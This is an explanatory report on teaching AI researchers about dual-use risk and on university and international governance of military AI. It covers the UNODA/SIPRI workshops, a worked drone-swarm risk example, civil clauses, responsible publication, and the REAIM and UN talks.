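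The project reached American academics through a two-day workshop in May 2025 at New York University and UN headquarters, where teachers compared ways of fitting dual-use risks into technical courses. On the second day they talked with senior officials, including Maritza Chan Valverde, chair of the General Assembly's First Committee. SIPRI describes the aim as narrowing the gap between technical experts, academics and policymakers. At an earlier event, Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Lab had attributed that gap partly to the many researchers who do not know that people working on governance want their help.

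### How the method works

The project's main teaching text is UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, published in July 2025 for teachers and for researchers reading on their own. It covers how decisions about developing and releasing research affect the chance of misuse, and includes a how-to guide of about twenty pages. UNODA and SIPRI had tried out teaching materials with students and educators beforehand.

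A teacher can also use UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025), a set of model slides for three sessions. The first session covers risk, the second covers governance, and the third sets out a three-step method for researchers to apply to their own work.

Researchers first map what could go wrong. They consider who might be harmed, whether the harm would be physical, digital or political, and what might follow from it. The slides suggest several established techniques. An event tree starts with an action, such as publishing code, and follows its possible consequences. A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes. In a Delphi exercise, experts give estimates separately, see the others' estimates and then revise their own. The slides also suggest red-teaming.

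The second step is to decide whether the risk is tolerable. Researchers can accept it, reduce it, avoid it by stopping the work, or transfer it to someone better placed to deal with it. UNODA considers acceptance unlikely when peace and security are at stake.

The third step is to choose how to intervene. Technical fixes change the product, while what UNODA calls diffusion fixes change who gets it and how. Researchers can also transfer the problem, either to colleagues and the wider field or up to the university, the government or lawmakers.

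Boulanin and colleagues illustrate this with a drone-swarm algorithm. Suppose a doctoral student has written software that lets twenty drones divide up an area and search it for earthquake survivors, and plans to post the code online.

For the mapping step, the student might draw an event tree, shown here with invented numbers. The student estimates that once the code is public, there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that an armed group will try to use it. If a group tries, it has a 1 in 5 chance of getting the swarm to fly, and if the swarm flies, a 1 in 2 chance of using it in an attack. Multiplying the three gives a 1 in 100 chance of an attack each year. UNODA's slides define risk as likelihood times impact, so if an attack with the swarm would cause 30 more casualties than the group could cause without it, the expected harm is 0.3 additional casualties a year.

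The student decides that this risk is too high to accept but doesn't justify abandoning a rescue tool, and looks for the step that would be easiest to make harder for an attacker. Without the module that runs the algorithm on commercial drones, a group might have only a 1 in 20 chance of getting the swarm to fly. That would cut the yearly chance of an attack to 1 in 400 and the expected harm to 0.075 casualties, a quarter of what it was. The student could publish the theory and a simulation, and give the module only to rescue organisations that identify themselves and explain what they want it for.

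A second danger on the map is that attackers can study public robotics code for security flaws and take control of other people's machines, as Righetti and Boulanin point out in *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Withholding the drone module does little to protect a rescue team whose swarm runs on code with a known flaw. The student would need a security review, and perhaps help from colleagues who know more about cybersecurity.

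The student may also need to transfer part of the problem, for instance by asking the university whether export control law covers the software. In another article on the project's blog, Brockmann recommends drawing on the staff who handle such laws. They already have ways to check recipients' identities, and they use a scale of technological maturity to help separate basic research from applied work. A swarm that has flown outdoors ranks higher on that scale than a proof on paper.

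All of the student's figures are easy to dispute. If the chance that an armed group tries the code is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the expected harm is ten times smaller. If another laboratory has already posted equally good software, withholding the module may prevent no attacks, while rescue teams still have to wait for permission. The slides give the formula but no threshold for tolerable risk, so two careful students could reach opposite decisions. UNODA's answer is to involve outsiders such as users, ethicists and lawmakers. The tree is still useful without reliable numbers because it shows the student which steps depend on decisions in the laboratory.

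Starting early also helps. The slides distinguish between risks that come from development decisions and those that come from diffusion decisions. Before writing any code, the student could have left out the ability to follow a moving person, which a search for people trapped under rubble does not need. Once the software is ready to post, the student may have to rebuild it to remove that ability.

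### What the project found in universities and companies

Many of the doctoral students at the workshops said it took considerable imagination to see how their work could later cause harm. This is partly because university laboratories do a lot of theoretical work that nobody could misuse directly. Boulanin and colleagues found the potential for misuse clearer in applied projects such as the drone swarm. But students also lacked the vocabulary and reference points to connect their research with international security. The researchers describe the students' understanding as superficial and uneven.

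Technical degrees rarely teach ethics or responsible innovation. Boulanin and colleagues name four universities as exceptions that have made some effort to do so: New York University, Delft University of Technology, Umeå University and Tallinn University of Technology. But three of the four had links to the project. New York and Tallinn hosted events, and a member of the advisory board held a chair at Umeå. The organisers would know most about the universities they worked with, so they may have missed others.

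Günzel's *Yellow vs Grey Robots*, also on the project's blog, gives a student's view. Günzel is an engineer who works on underwater research robots, which are usually yellow, while military ones are grey. A colleague remarked that a partner in one project could simply paint the robot grey and sell it to the military. Günzel had never had to take an ethics course, even for a master's degree, and fellow students tended to say that somebody else would do controversial work if they refused. The same reasoning leads Alpha and Beta to release untested models. A course can help students recognise this reasoning, but it cannot stop a competitor from taking the job.

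Universities have practical reasons for not teaching about misuse. Günzel saw professors in a bachelor's programme under accreditation face pressure to add the new skills employers wanted every year without dropping the fundamentals. In some countries the government sets the curriculum, so even a willing professor has little room to change it. Professors of robotics and AI also told the project team that academia gives them too few means and incentives to think about misuse, a problem that extends to promotion and publishing.

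Small companies reported similar gaps. They commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they had few resources to address them. Teaching materials from civil society groups were of limited help because most were in English and few connected AI with peace and security issues other than weapons.

### What universities and governments could do

Boulanin and colleagues mainly advise professors to discuss misuse in technical classes. A robotics lecturer who has just taught swarm control could spend half an hour on who else might want it and what a designer could change to reduce the risk. This avoids adding another course to a full timetable, and the handbook offers activities for lecturers who have never taught the subject. However, the approach depends on lecturers volunteering, and those least interested in teaching about misuse are the least likely to volunteer.

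The researchers also want senior academics to set an example. Professors with permanent posts can usually choose what they study and how they share it, so they are freer to be cautious than doctoral students who need publications. They can also bring students together with lawyers and social scientists, and use peer review and prizes to encourage colleagues to consider the consequences of their work.

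Governments, individually or through regional organisations such as the EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, could encourage universities to make responsible innovation a core part of AI degrees. Boulanin and colleagues also recommend public facilities for testing AI systems independently. These would give small companies and academics access to expertise they cannot afford, and give ministries advice that does not come from the companies they regulate. The researchers suggest that governments with money but little expertise pay for academic or civil society research on better guidance.

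Righetti and Boulanin go further and propose that funding agencies require a risk assessment before they pay for a project. Unlike a workshop, this would reach researchers who have no interest in the subject. But applicants may treat the assessment as one more form and copy last year's answers. Teaching and funding rules would probably work better together, because students would have a reason to learn the method and would know how to use it when they applied for funding.

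### Whether the teaching changes what researchers do

UNODA's accounts of the Tallinn and Lisbon workshops record who attended and what they did there. These accounts are evidence of the project's reach, particularly across countries whose governments agree on little, but attendance and certificates cannot show whether anyone later changed a design or consulted an ethics board.

Boulanin and colleagues see clear evidence that civilian AI researchers and companies have become more aware of security risks over the past five years. They attribute the change mainly to the spread of generative AI, fears about the 2024 elections, and wars and political change. They do not credit their own workshops, and their evidence of progress comes largely from big companies. In November 2025, they found that efforts to make teaching about misuse routine in universities remained limited.

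The researchers acknowledge that their evidence on students and small companies is anecdotal. Students applied to attend, and the organisers picked them partly for their motivation. If even these students had trouble connecting their work with security, less interested ones probably know no more. This inference could be wrong, because students who already knew the subject had less reason to apply for an introductory workshop. Selection is a bigger problem for judging the teaching, because a motivated student who behaves carefully a year later might have done so anyway.

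Closed-door meetings have similar strengths and weaknesses. The faculty roundtable in Lisbon took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. A professor can then admit that nobody in the department has heard of export controls, and a company can admit that it has no process for spotting misuse. Such meetings are useful for finding problems and their causes. But outsiders cannot check the remarks or tell whether "commonly reported" means six companies or sixty. The people who ran the project also wrote up its findings, and there is no independent count to compare with theirs.

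Research on engineering education suggests that a short course may not be enough. Günzel cites a study by Erin Cech, who found that students' concern for public welfare declined during their engineering degrees. Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" that treats social questions as separate from technical ones. Günzel also cites Mitcham and Englehardt, who found that engineering students tend to come to ethics courses with a negative attitude, and Taebi and Kastenberg, who found that engineering departments often undervalue research on ethics. A two-day course in Lisbon may not restore concern for others that years of technical training have reduced. Students are more likely to see these questions as part of their job if their own engineering lecturers lead the discussion, and Günzel recommends compulsory seminars of that kind.

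As Günzel describes them, these studies concern attitudes more than behaviour. An engineer may care about misuse and still post the code because a deadline is close. The toxic molecule case is more encouraging, since the scientists held back details when they published. But that was one small company responding to a direct request about its own product, and most students will first face the question in a made-up scenario.

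A future round of workshops could test the effect directly. If more suitable students apply than there are places, the organisers could choose among them by lottery and ask both groups a year later whether they had assessed a project for misuse or sought advice before publishing. Checking project records would be more reliable, because people tend to overstate their own good behaviour. If each group had 90 students and 10% of those who missed out had sought advice, a rate of 25% among those who attended would probably be distinguishable from chance, but 15% would not. Detecting an improvement that small would require several hundred students in each group.

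## How universities handle military work and risky publications

Universities affect military AI by deciding whether to do military work and how to publish research that others could misuse. Junior researchers rarely control either decision. A doctoral student may have learned to assess a drone-swarm algorithm for misuse, but the student still needs publications to get a job and works in a laboratory that depends on its funders, at a university that may have no policy on working with armed forces.

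### The boycott of KAIST

By March 2018 the South Korean science and technology university KAIST had opened a centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Fortune (2018), citing Korean media, reported that the centre would produce software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Hanwha's record added to the concern, as researchers said the company had developed cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry robot (Times Higher Education, *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*).

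Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST for assurances, waited two weeks and then organised a boycott. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they pledged to stop collaborating with any part of the university until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". KAIST did not have to close the centre or break with Hanwha to end the boycott.

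KAIST's president, Shin, responded quickly. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* quotes him denying any intention to build such weapons and saying the centre's aims were logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on the weapons named in the letter. The signatories accepted this and called off the boycott.

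Discover Magazine's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* overstates the result in its headline, since KAIST denied having such a project and promised only not to work on one kind of weapon. The article is more convincing on why the threat had force. Researchers had signed letters about autonomous weapons before, including one in 2017 that asked the United Nations for a ban, but this time they singled out one university and threatened to withhold their expertise from it. The threat worked much like the fine in the example of Alpha and Beta, because it put all of KAIST's civilian collaborations at risk over one laboratory. An arms company would have had less to lose, because it has little need for joint papers with foreign professors.

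But the promise was hard to check. The signatories relied on the president's word, and its central phrase is vague. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out that "meaningful" control has no measurable criteria when a weapon acts quickly or as part of a swarm. Unmanned navigation, which Shin listed among the centre's legitimate aims, can guide an armed drone as well as a delivery drone. KAIST could have fully kept its promise and still produced research that Hanwha found useful for weapons.

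### Germany's civil clauses

Some German universities have a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), which commits them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986 as a voluntary commitment, according to *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026). Disputes over work with the arms industry recurred, so the state of Bremen wrote the clause into its higher education law in 2015. Thuringia has a similar law, and the trade union ver.di counts about 70 universities that have adopted clauses of varying scope.

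Dual-use research makes these clauses hard to apply. AStA Uni Paderborn's *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (2026), a guide from a student union, gives the example of a robotic arm that can save lives in everyday use and also serve an army. Critics complain that the clauses put whole fields under suspicion. A university that considers only the researcher's purpose will approve the earthquake-rescue swarm, even though an army could download the code the next day, while one that considers only the funder will turn down a defence ministry's grant for research on burns.

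Political pressure on the clauses has grown since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. At first, universities and science organisations cut ties with Russia and discussed how to keep sensitive technology from spreading, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2024), a foundation close to the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU). But *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran, 2026) describes how politicians have increasingly asked universities to contribute to defence.

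Bavaria went furthest, with a law that forbids universities to have civil clauses, which bar professors from doing military research. A group around the education union GEW challenged the law, but the Bavarian Constitutional Court upheld most of it in March 2026 (Stemmler, 2026, *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*). The judges struck down one provision, which required universities to work with the armed forces whenever the ministry decided that national security demanded it. According to Junge Welt's *Teilerfolg* (2026), they found that it violated academic freedom and the rule of law.

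The German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents 272 universities, wants each of them to decide for itself how to contribute to peace and security, according to its April resolution *On security-related research and development at universities* (2026). In the German text, HRK also stresses that all contributions to security-related research have equal worth. Leaving the decision to universities is hard to reconcile with both Bavaria's ban on civil clauses and Bremen's law requiring them.

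The University of Kassel's senate voted to change the university's own clause on 4 November 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reported. The old wording committed research and teaching exclusively to peaceful aims and said they should serve civilian purposes. Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* (2026), the website of a staff campaign, warned that the new wording would allow military research and teaching. The campaigners wanted to keep the clause and add an elected ethics commission that could make binding decisions on cases like the robotic arm. Students occupied the university in protest. Stephan Theobald, an engineering professor on the senate, explained the change in Universität Kassel's *Zivilklausel*, a podcast episode about academic freedom and university autonomy.

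Bremen may be next to abolish its clause. On 3 December 2026 the CDU and the liberal FDP announced that they wanted this and would go to court over the clause. Henrike Müller, the Green politician who introduced the 2015 motion and is now Bremen's science minister, also wants to abolish it.

It is hard to know how much military research the clauses have prevented, because a professor who expects a refusal may never apply for the grant, leaving no record. The repeated disputes in Bremen before 2015 suggest that a voluntary clause settled less than its supporters hoped, though it gave them grounds to object.

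### Dual-use projects in EU research funding

A university's main sources of money may change even if it keeps its clause. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, has long funded only research with civilian applications. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034. Research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva said it would be "open to dual use by default" and called the division between civilian and defence applications often artificial, Science|Business reported. The Commission had earlier suggested exempting only the European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that helps turn new technology into products, from the civilian-only rule.

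The European Parliament was split over dual-use research. One member, Lakos, welcomed a broader outlook after 40 years of purely civilian research, while René Repasi of the Socialists and Democrats was among the sceptics, according to Science|Business. In September 2025, national research ministers favoured dual-use projects but attached conditions (Agence Europe, *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*).

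The Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, agreed on a negotiating position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034 on 26 June 2026 (outlined in ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026)). The position would let the European Innovation Council fund purely defence projects, up to a budget cap. The European University Association objects that it also spreads dual-use research well beyond a limited part of the programme. The association would prefer to confine such research to clearly labelled calls for proposals, with strong safeguards.

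Labelling affects how many projects a university has to check. Suppose Bremen's law survives and a Bremen laboratory joins a European project on robot navigation. The university can check only the calls that allow dual-use work if there are few of them, but if every call allows it, the university has to ask about every project whether a partner in another country plans a military use and whether its own share of the work is still peaceful.

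The plan was not final when the Council took its position. That position is the mandate for talks with the Parliament, and the size of the budget depends on a wider agreement on EU spending (ERA Portal Austria, 2026).

### Publishing between full release and secrecy

Universities that refuse all military contracts still publish research that armies and criminals can read. In Germany, the public debate about this began with biology. Britta Siegmund, who co-chairs a national committee on security-relevant research, dates it to 2012, when two papers described mutations that gave an organism new abilities (interviewed in *Militärforschung*, 2026). AI researchers have argued over "responsible publication" mainly in the past five years. Boulanin and colleagues list several measures between open and closed publication, and think it a mistake to treat those two as the only options. The table applies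 these measures to the drone-swarm algorithm.

| Measure | What the student might do | Cost to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Ask reviewers to look for possible misuse as well as errors | None, unless the reviewers ask for cuts |
| Ethics board | Consult the university's ethics and legal staff before posting the code | None directly, but publication may be delayed |
| Omitted details | Explain the method but leave out the settings that make it work on real drones | Other researchers can follow the reasoning but may not get the same results |
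| Reduced functionality | Release a version that controls five simulated drones | Others can test the principle, but not the claim that it works with twenty real ones |
| Vetted partners | Share the full code only with laboratories the university trusts | Only those laboratories can check the results |

The first two measures barely hinder science, but they only produce advice. They can also come too late, as when peer review starts after the student has already posted the code online. The other three make the work harder to misuse by making it harder to use at all, so they also hinder honest researchers.

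The scientists in the toxic molecule experiment left out details, so readers have to take part of the result on trust. That is reasonable when the missing details would help someone make a poison, but harder to justify once other groups have published the same method. Withholding can also hide mistakes. If the student's swarm works only in good weather, a rescue team would want to know, and an independent laboratory with the full code would probably find out.

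Vetted access may also be unfair, because a university is most likely to trust laboratories it already knows, which are often in rich, allied countries. A journal could reduce the problem by asking one independent laboratory to repeat the experiment with the full code and report whether it worked, without publishing the code.

When the danger comes from personal data, researchers can also use differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person was in the data. Other researchers can study the overall pattern, though with less precision. Differential privacy does not stop someone from misusing a published research method.

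### Careers, conferences and export controls

Many large universities already have a board that can advise on misuse, export control and ethics, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves. Boulanin and colleagues heard that scholars, especially junior ones, often overlook the board and sometimes ignore a requirement to consult it.

They have little career incentive to do otherwise. Promotion committees do not reward researchers for assessing and reducing misuse, and the pressure to "publish or perish" penalises delay. Suppose the student spends two months consulting the board and building a reduced version of the software. If a rival publishes first, the student may lose credit for the discovery. The precautions benefit strangers rather than the student, and nobody will ever know if they prevent an attack. Researchers also get no credit for talking to lawyers or social scientists,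 who might spot a danger that engineers miss.

Senior academics could change this by counting such work when they hire and promote. Another approach is to check research at a point researchers cannot avoid. Machine-learning conferences have started to do this. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest, asks authors to include a statement on the wider impact of their work. The statement takes little time to write, but authors are assessing their own work, and they have little reason to emphasize its dangers when they want the paper accepted.

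Funders can ask for more because they decide whether to support work before it begins. The EU's civilian-only rule is a strict condition, but it applies to a project's purpose and does not prevent others from misusing the results.

Export controls are legally binding but cover only part of what universities do. They require a licence to send listed dual-use goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and an email can count as an export. European and American rules generally exempt basic research and information that is already public. A theoretical paper on swarms would therefore normally need no licence, while sending unpublished flight software to a colleague overseas might. Because the law may restrict sending a file to one foreign colleague but not a similar file that anyone can download, it is a poor substitute for a researcher's own judgement about what to release.

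### How academic AI reaches surveillance and weapons

Academic research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, often appears to be used outside the university, which makes risky publications a greater concern. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues linked papers from a long-running conference to later patents that built on them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that they analysed more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, and Trinity College Dublin says the work spanned four decades.

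Nature Asia (2025) reports that the number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, with the United States and China far ahead of other countries. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, the researchers found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, for example by detecting faces, following people while they shopped or analysing homes and streets. Authors often obscured this by calling people "objects".

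These figures are good evidence that university research feeds into surveillance technology, but weaker evidence of how much surveillance takes place, because companies never use many of their patents. Part of the fivefold rise must also reflect the growth of computer vision itself. Extracting data about people is also a broad category. Driverless cars have to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and the same technique can be used to track protesters through a city.

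An earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a narrower definition. Its researchers looked at English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 and separated work such as facial recognition from the rest of computer vision, reasoning that only a small part of the field may be relevant to any particular concern. They also noted that these algorithms often have harmless commercial uses, such as tagging friends in photographs. The two studies address different questions, so their results cannot establish how much of the field is dangerous.

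The link to weapons is less well measured, but there are clear examples. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 48 Chinese universities and 45 companies were working on unmanned or autonomous undersea vehicles by 2021. Tianjin's city government advertised dozens of such vehicles as suitable for both civilian and military use. The researchers also argue that weapons developers can build on published methods for driverless cars and computer vision, and that the engineers they need are not especially scarce.

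The 2024 paper warns that governments may restrict civilian research as autonomous weapons become central to national defence, which it expects within perhaps five to ten years. States may treat machine learning as a military secret, and could censor papers, stop researchers from travelling and direct university funding towards military needs. The United States has already barred some Chinese researchers from entering and blacklisted several Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons.

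The researchers think such restrictions would also fail. They cite the V-Bat, a military drone that can fly in swarms. Its manufacturer says the drone's autonomy requires 100 trillion computing operations a second, while the American export limit for chips was 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. A rule aimed at the most powerful chips therefore does not restrict the kind used on drones. Keeping people out can also backfire. During the early Cold War, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to found China's rocket programme.

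The argument about chips is strong for small drones but weaker for military planning systems based on large language models, which run on big clusters of advanced chips. The prediction about censorship is more speculative. It comes from AI researchers, who have an interest in keeping their field open. Visa bans on some nationalities are also still far from general control of publications. The researchers propose protecting military data and finished weapons models, and leaving basic research alone.

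### Refusing military work or taking part

People who want universities to refuse military work can point to KAIST, where researchers secured a promise because they were willing to stop working with the university. A university that depends on defence money would find it harder to walk away from that work. Refusal also protects people who never chose to work on weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned in 2025 that defence contracts can limit what a department publishes and whom it hires, and can draw students into secret projects. They also warned, less familiarly, that military work might make a university a lawful target. Under the Geneva Conventions' Additional Protocol I, a civilian object can become one if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and it is unsettled how this applies to a university's models or computers.

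Refusing military work has limited effect because armies can usually find someone else to do it. If the necessary skills are as widespread as the 2024 paper claims, one university's refusal will delay a weapon only slightly, and may leave the work to less careful people. The engineering students who said someone else would do the job were making a familiar excuse, but it is sometimes accurate. Refusal is most effective when many researchers act together against an institution that needs them, as they did in 2018.

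The case for researchers taking part is that armies need their expertise. AI systems often fail when conditions differ from their training, so a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that military officials lack the expertise to write good tests for such failures, and that AI researchers have been largely absent when governments discuss the rules. One contributor to the 2025 paper works at the US Army War College, and so has some direct knowledge of the military but also a reason to favour cooperation. Researchers could help design the tests without building weapons or seeing secret data, since each government would run the tests with its own staff.

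National defence is also an argument for military research at universities. The 2024 paper would ideally ban autonomous weapons, but concedes that developing them might become necessary if an aggressive power built ones that nothing else could stop. German politicians argue more broadly from national defence when they ask universities to help after Russia's invasion. The argument justifies some military research, but it does not show that every university must do it or that students should have no say.

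Both papers by Simmons-Edler and colleagues fall between the two positions. The 2024 paper recommends that universities treat military funding as many already treat industry funding, with ethics training and administrative oversight, but does not call for them to give it up. The 2025 paper adds that universities should disclose military funding and links, keep civilian and military staff and equipment apart, and involve students and young researchers in secret work only if they opt in. Review boards could examine AI projects as they already examine experiments on people.

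These rules would suit both universities with a civil clause and those with a defence laboratory, because both have to decide what counts as military work. They would have helped at KAIST, where foreign researchers learned about the centre's supposed plans from the press. But they would do little in the case of the drone-swarm student, whose project has no military funding to disclose but whose code may still end up in a weapon.

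## Seats for companies and academics in the international talks on military AI

Researchers who want to influence military AI without working on it can try to shape the rules that governments write. Outsiders now have some access to all three main international settings: the REAIM summits, the UN General Assembly's exchanges on military AI, and the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. But states control the final texts, and only they can adopt them.

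| | REAIM summits | UN exchanges of June 2026 | CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may attend | States, companies, academics and civil society | All UN members, international organisations, academics, civil society and companies | 128 member states, with other organisations as observers |
| Who may speak | Participants of every kind | Invited speakers, then anyone from the floor | Member states, and observers if no member state blocks them |
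| Who drafts | States, drawing on an expert commission | UNODA, which writes a factual summary | Member states, partly behind closed doors |
| Who decides | Each state chooses whether to endorse the text | Nobody, though the General Assembly can vote on a follow-up | Member states, by consensus |

Companies and academics have the widest access at the UN exchanges, which could not adopt anything. Their access is least secure at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the only one of the three forums that can produce a treaty.

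### The REAIM summits

Two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, started REAIM and hosted its first two summits. Each summit has ended with a voluntary text for states to endorse. The figures below come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
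| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by 26 February | No | No |

Accounts of the 2026 summit differ on how many states attended and how many endorsed its outcome. RSIS counts 85 states in attendance. The German news site heise online mentions both 80 states and more than 80 delegations, which looks like the same figure rounded, so 85 is probably right. Endorsements rose after the summit closed on 5 February. Heise online reported 35 at the close (41% of 85), and RSIS reported 40 (47%) three weeks later. HCSS (2026), a think tank in The Hague, put the number at more than 40.

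RSIS attributes the drop mainly to lost momentum. The summit took place months later than planned, and by then United States relations with both China and Europe had worsened. Some observers think the new UN talks drew states away from REAIM. RSIS rejects this because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship shows what those two countries intended, but another government with few diplomats could still have decided that one forum on military AI was enough.

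The REAIM summits have had more success in broadening the debate. UNIDIR (2025) credits them, together with a separate political declaration on military AI, with moving it beyond autonomous weapons to other military uses. The range of attendees probably helped, since companies sell armed forces far more planning and intelligence software than autonomous weapons.

About 1,200 people attended the summit in A Coruña. The day before, HCSS and a Canadian think tank ran a workshop on a common management chart that shows who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. Participants applied the chart to the stages of a military AI system's life and looked for points where oversight might lapse. One such point is when a company hands the system over to an army, which civilian and military rules both largely fail to cover. At the summit, UN representatives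 started work on voluntary measures for companies that supply military AI.

### How an expert report reached an agreed text

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM at the 2023 summit, and HCSS runs its secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. According to HCSS, the report was presented to diplomats during that autumn's First Committee, where the UN's disarmament chief also spoke. Five commissioners presented it again in A Coruña.

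States used some of the report. In paragraph 4 of *Pathways to Action*, they take note of it by name. In paragraph 9 of the REAIM text, they invite governments, companies and academics to promote a "responsible by design" approach, which means applying the principles of responsible use from the earliest planning until a system leaves service. This is the clearest example across the three settings of agreed wording that came from outside the negotiations.

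For a company that makes target-recognition software, the approach might mean that before anyone collects training data, while the design is still easy to change, the company decides how an operator can question an identification. But the text is voluntary and sets up no review, so nobody would check whether the company did this.

RSIS compared *Pathways to Action* with the commission's five core recommendations and found that it included two of them. States agreed to ground military AI in ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. The document leaves out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help countries build their capacity. The two it includes largely restate what states already accept, while the other three would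 have required them to spend money or give up some freedom of action.

The nuclear recommendation had little chance of success. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations record. Six of the nine states that voted against have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

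A government that helped found REAIM also created the commission and chose its secretariat, so the commission's success is weak evidence of how a company or university would fare with its own proposal. Outsiders might have suggested other passages too. Paragraph 11 warns that artificial general intelligence, or even superintelligence, may develop faster than methods for checking that systems are safe. AI companies and safety researchers often express this concern, but the text does not show who suggested the wording.

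*Pathways to Action* asks little of industry. It recommends that states raise awareness of REAIM's principles among their own companies, that companies work on how people interact with machines, and that future hosts strengthen links with industry. The recommendation on testing in paragraph 15 could affect suppliers more, because it encourages states to write testing requirements into their procurement rules.

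### The General Assembly's exchanges

The General Assembly decides by vote, so one government cannot block it. Its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, led to a report by the Secretary-General (A/80/78) in June 2025. The report's summary draws on submissions from states, and replies from everyone else are in a separate part that begins on page 88. The contents list for that part includes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Global Commission, and AutoNorms, a university research project on autonomous weapons.

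Diplomats who read only the summary would therefore have missed most of what outsiders proposed. But the separation was not complete. UNODA's agenda for the June 2026 meeting, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), credits outsiders as well as states with the report's coverage of how AI interacts with biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons.

The second resolution, 80/58, created the June meeting and passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against it, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation feared that the resolution would start the UN toward global governance of AI.

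The sponsors had already made the plan very modest. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, describes the negotiations in Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026). One delegation wanted assurance that the meeting would have no official status, and others that it would not commit them to any position later. Someone suggested webinars, possibly to save money and let more countries join, but few delegations liked the idea. The sponsors settled on the word "exchanges" because it was broad enough for most delegations.

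UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, as reproduced by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), opened the meeting to the "full participation" of academics, scientists, civil society and industry as well as states. Sessions 2 to 8, which covered most of the substance, had 17 listed speakers.

| Background | Speakers | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3 | Microsoft, HAVELSAN, ideaForge |
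| Universities | 5 | Tsinghua, Johns Hopkins, Australian National University, University of Southern Denmark, FLACSO Ecuador |
| Research institutes and non-profit groups | 4 | SIPRI, ICT4Peace, NPSGLOBAL, Network for Security, Strategy and Technology Institute |
| Governments and UN bodies | 3 | Kenya's defence ministry, the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, UNIDIR |
| Others | 2 | ICRC, the law firm Lexbridge |

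UNODA included Michael Karimian of Microsoft in the session on design, development and testing. Arif Furkan Mendi of HAVELSAN, a Turkish defence software company, was to speak on current trends, and Rahul Singh of the Indian drone maker ideaForge on sale, procurement and decommissioning. The United States did not attend, and the agenda lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Palantir, even though Palantir's work on Maven made that system one of the main examples at the meeting.

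The UN does not usually broadcast or transcribe informal meetings, so the three companies' proposals are hard to trace. Klare reports that participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed anything binding. The participants reached no consensus but largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

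*Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), by the non-profit Privacy International, called for a moratorium on AI that supports the use of force, including software that advises commanders, until states agree on rules and safeguards. Companies would stop supplying such systems in the meantime. They would also have to explain what personal data their military products process and on what legal basis.

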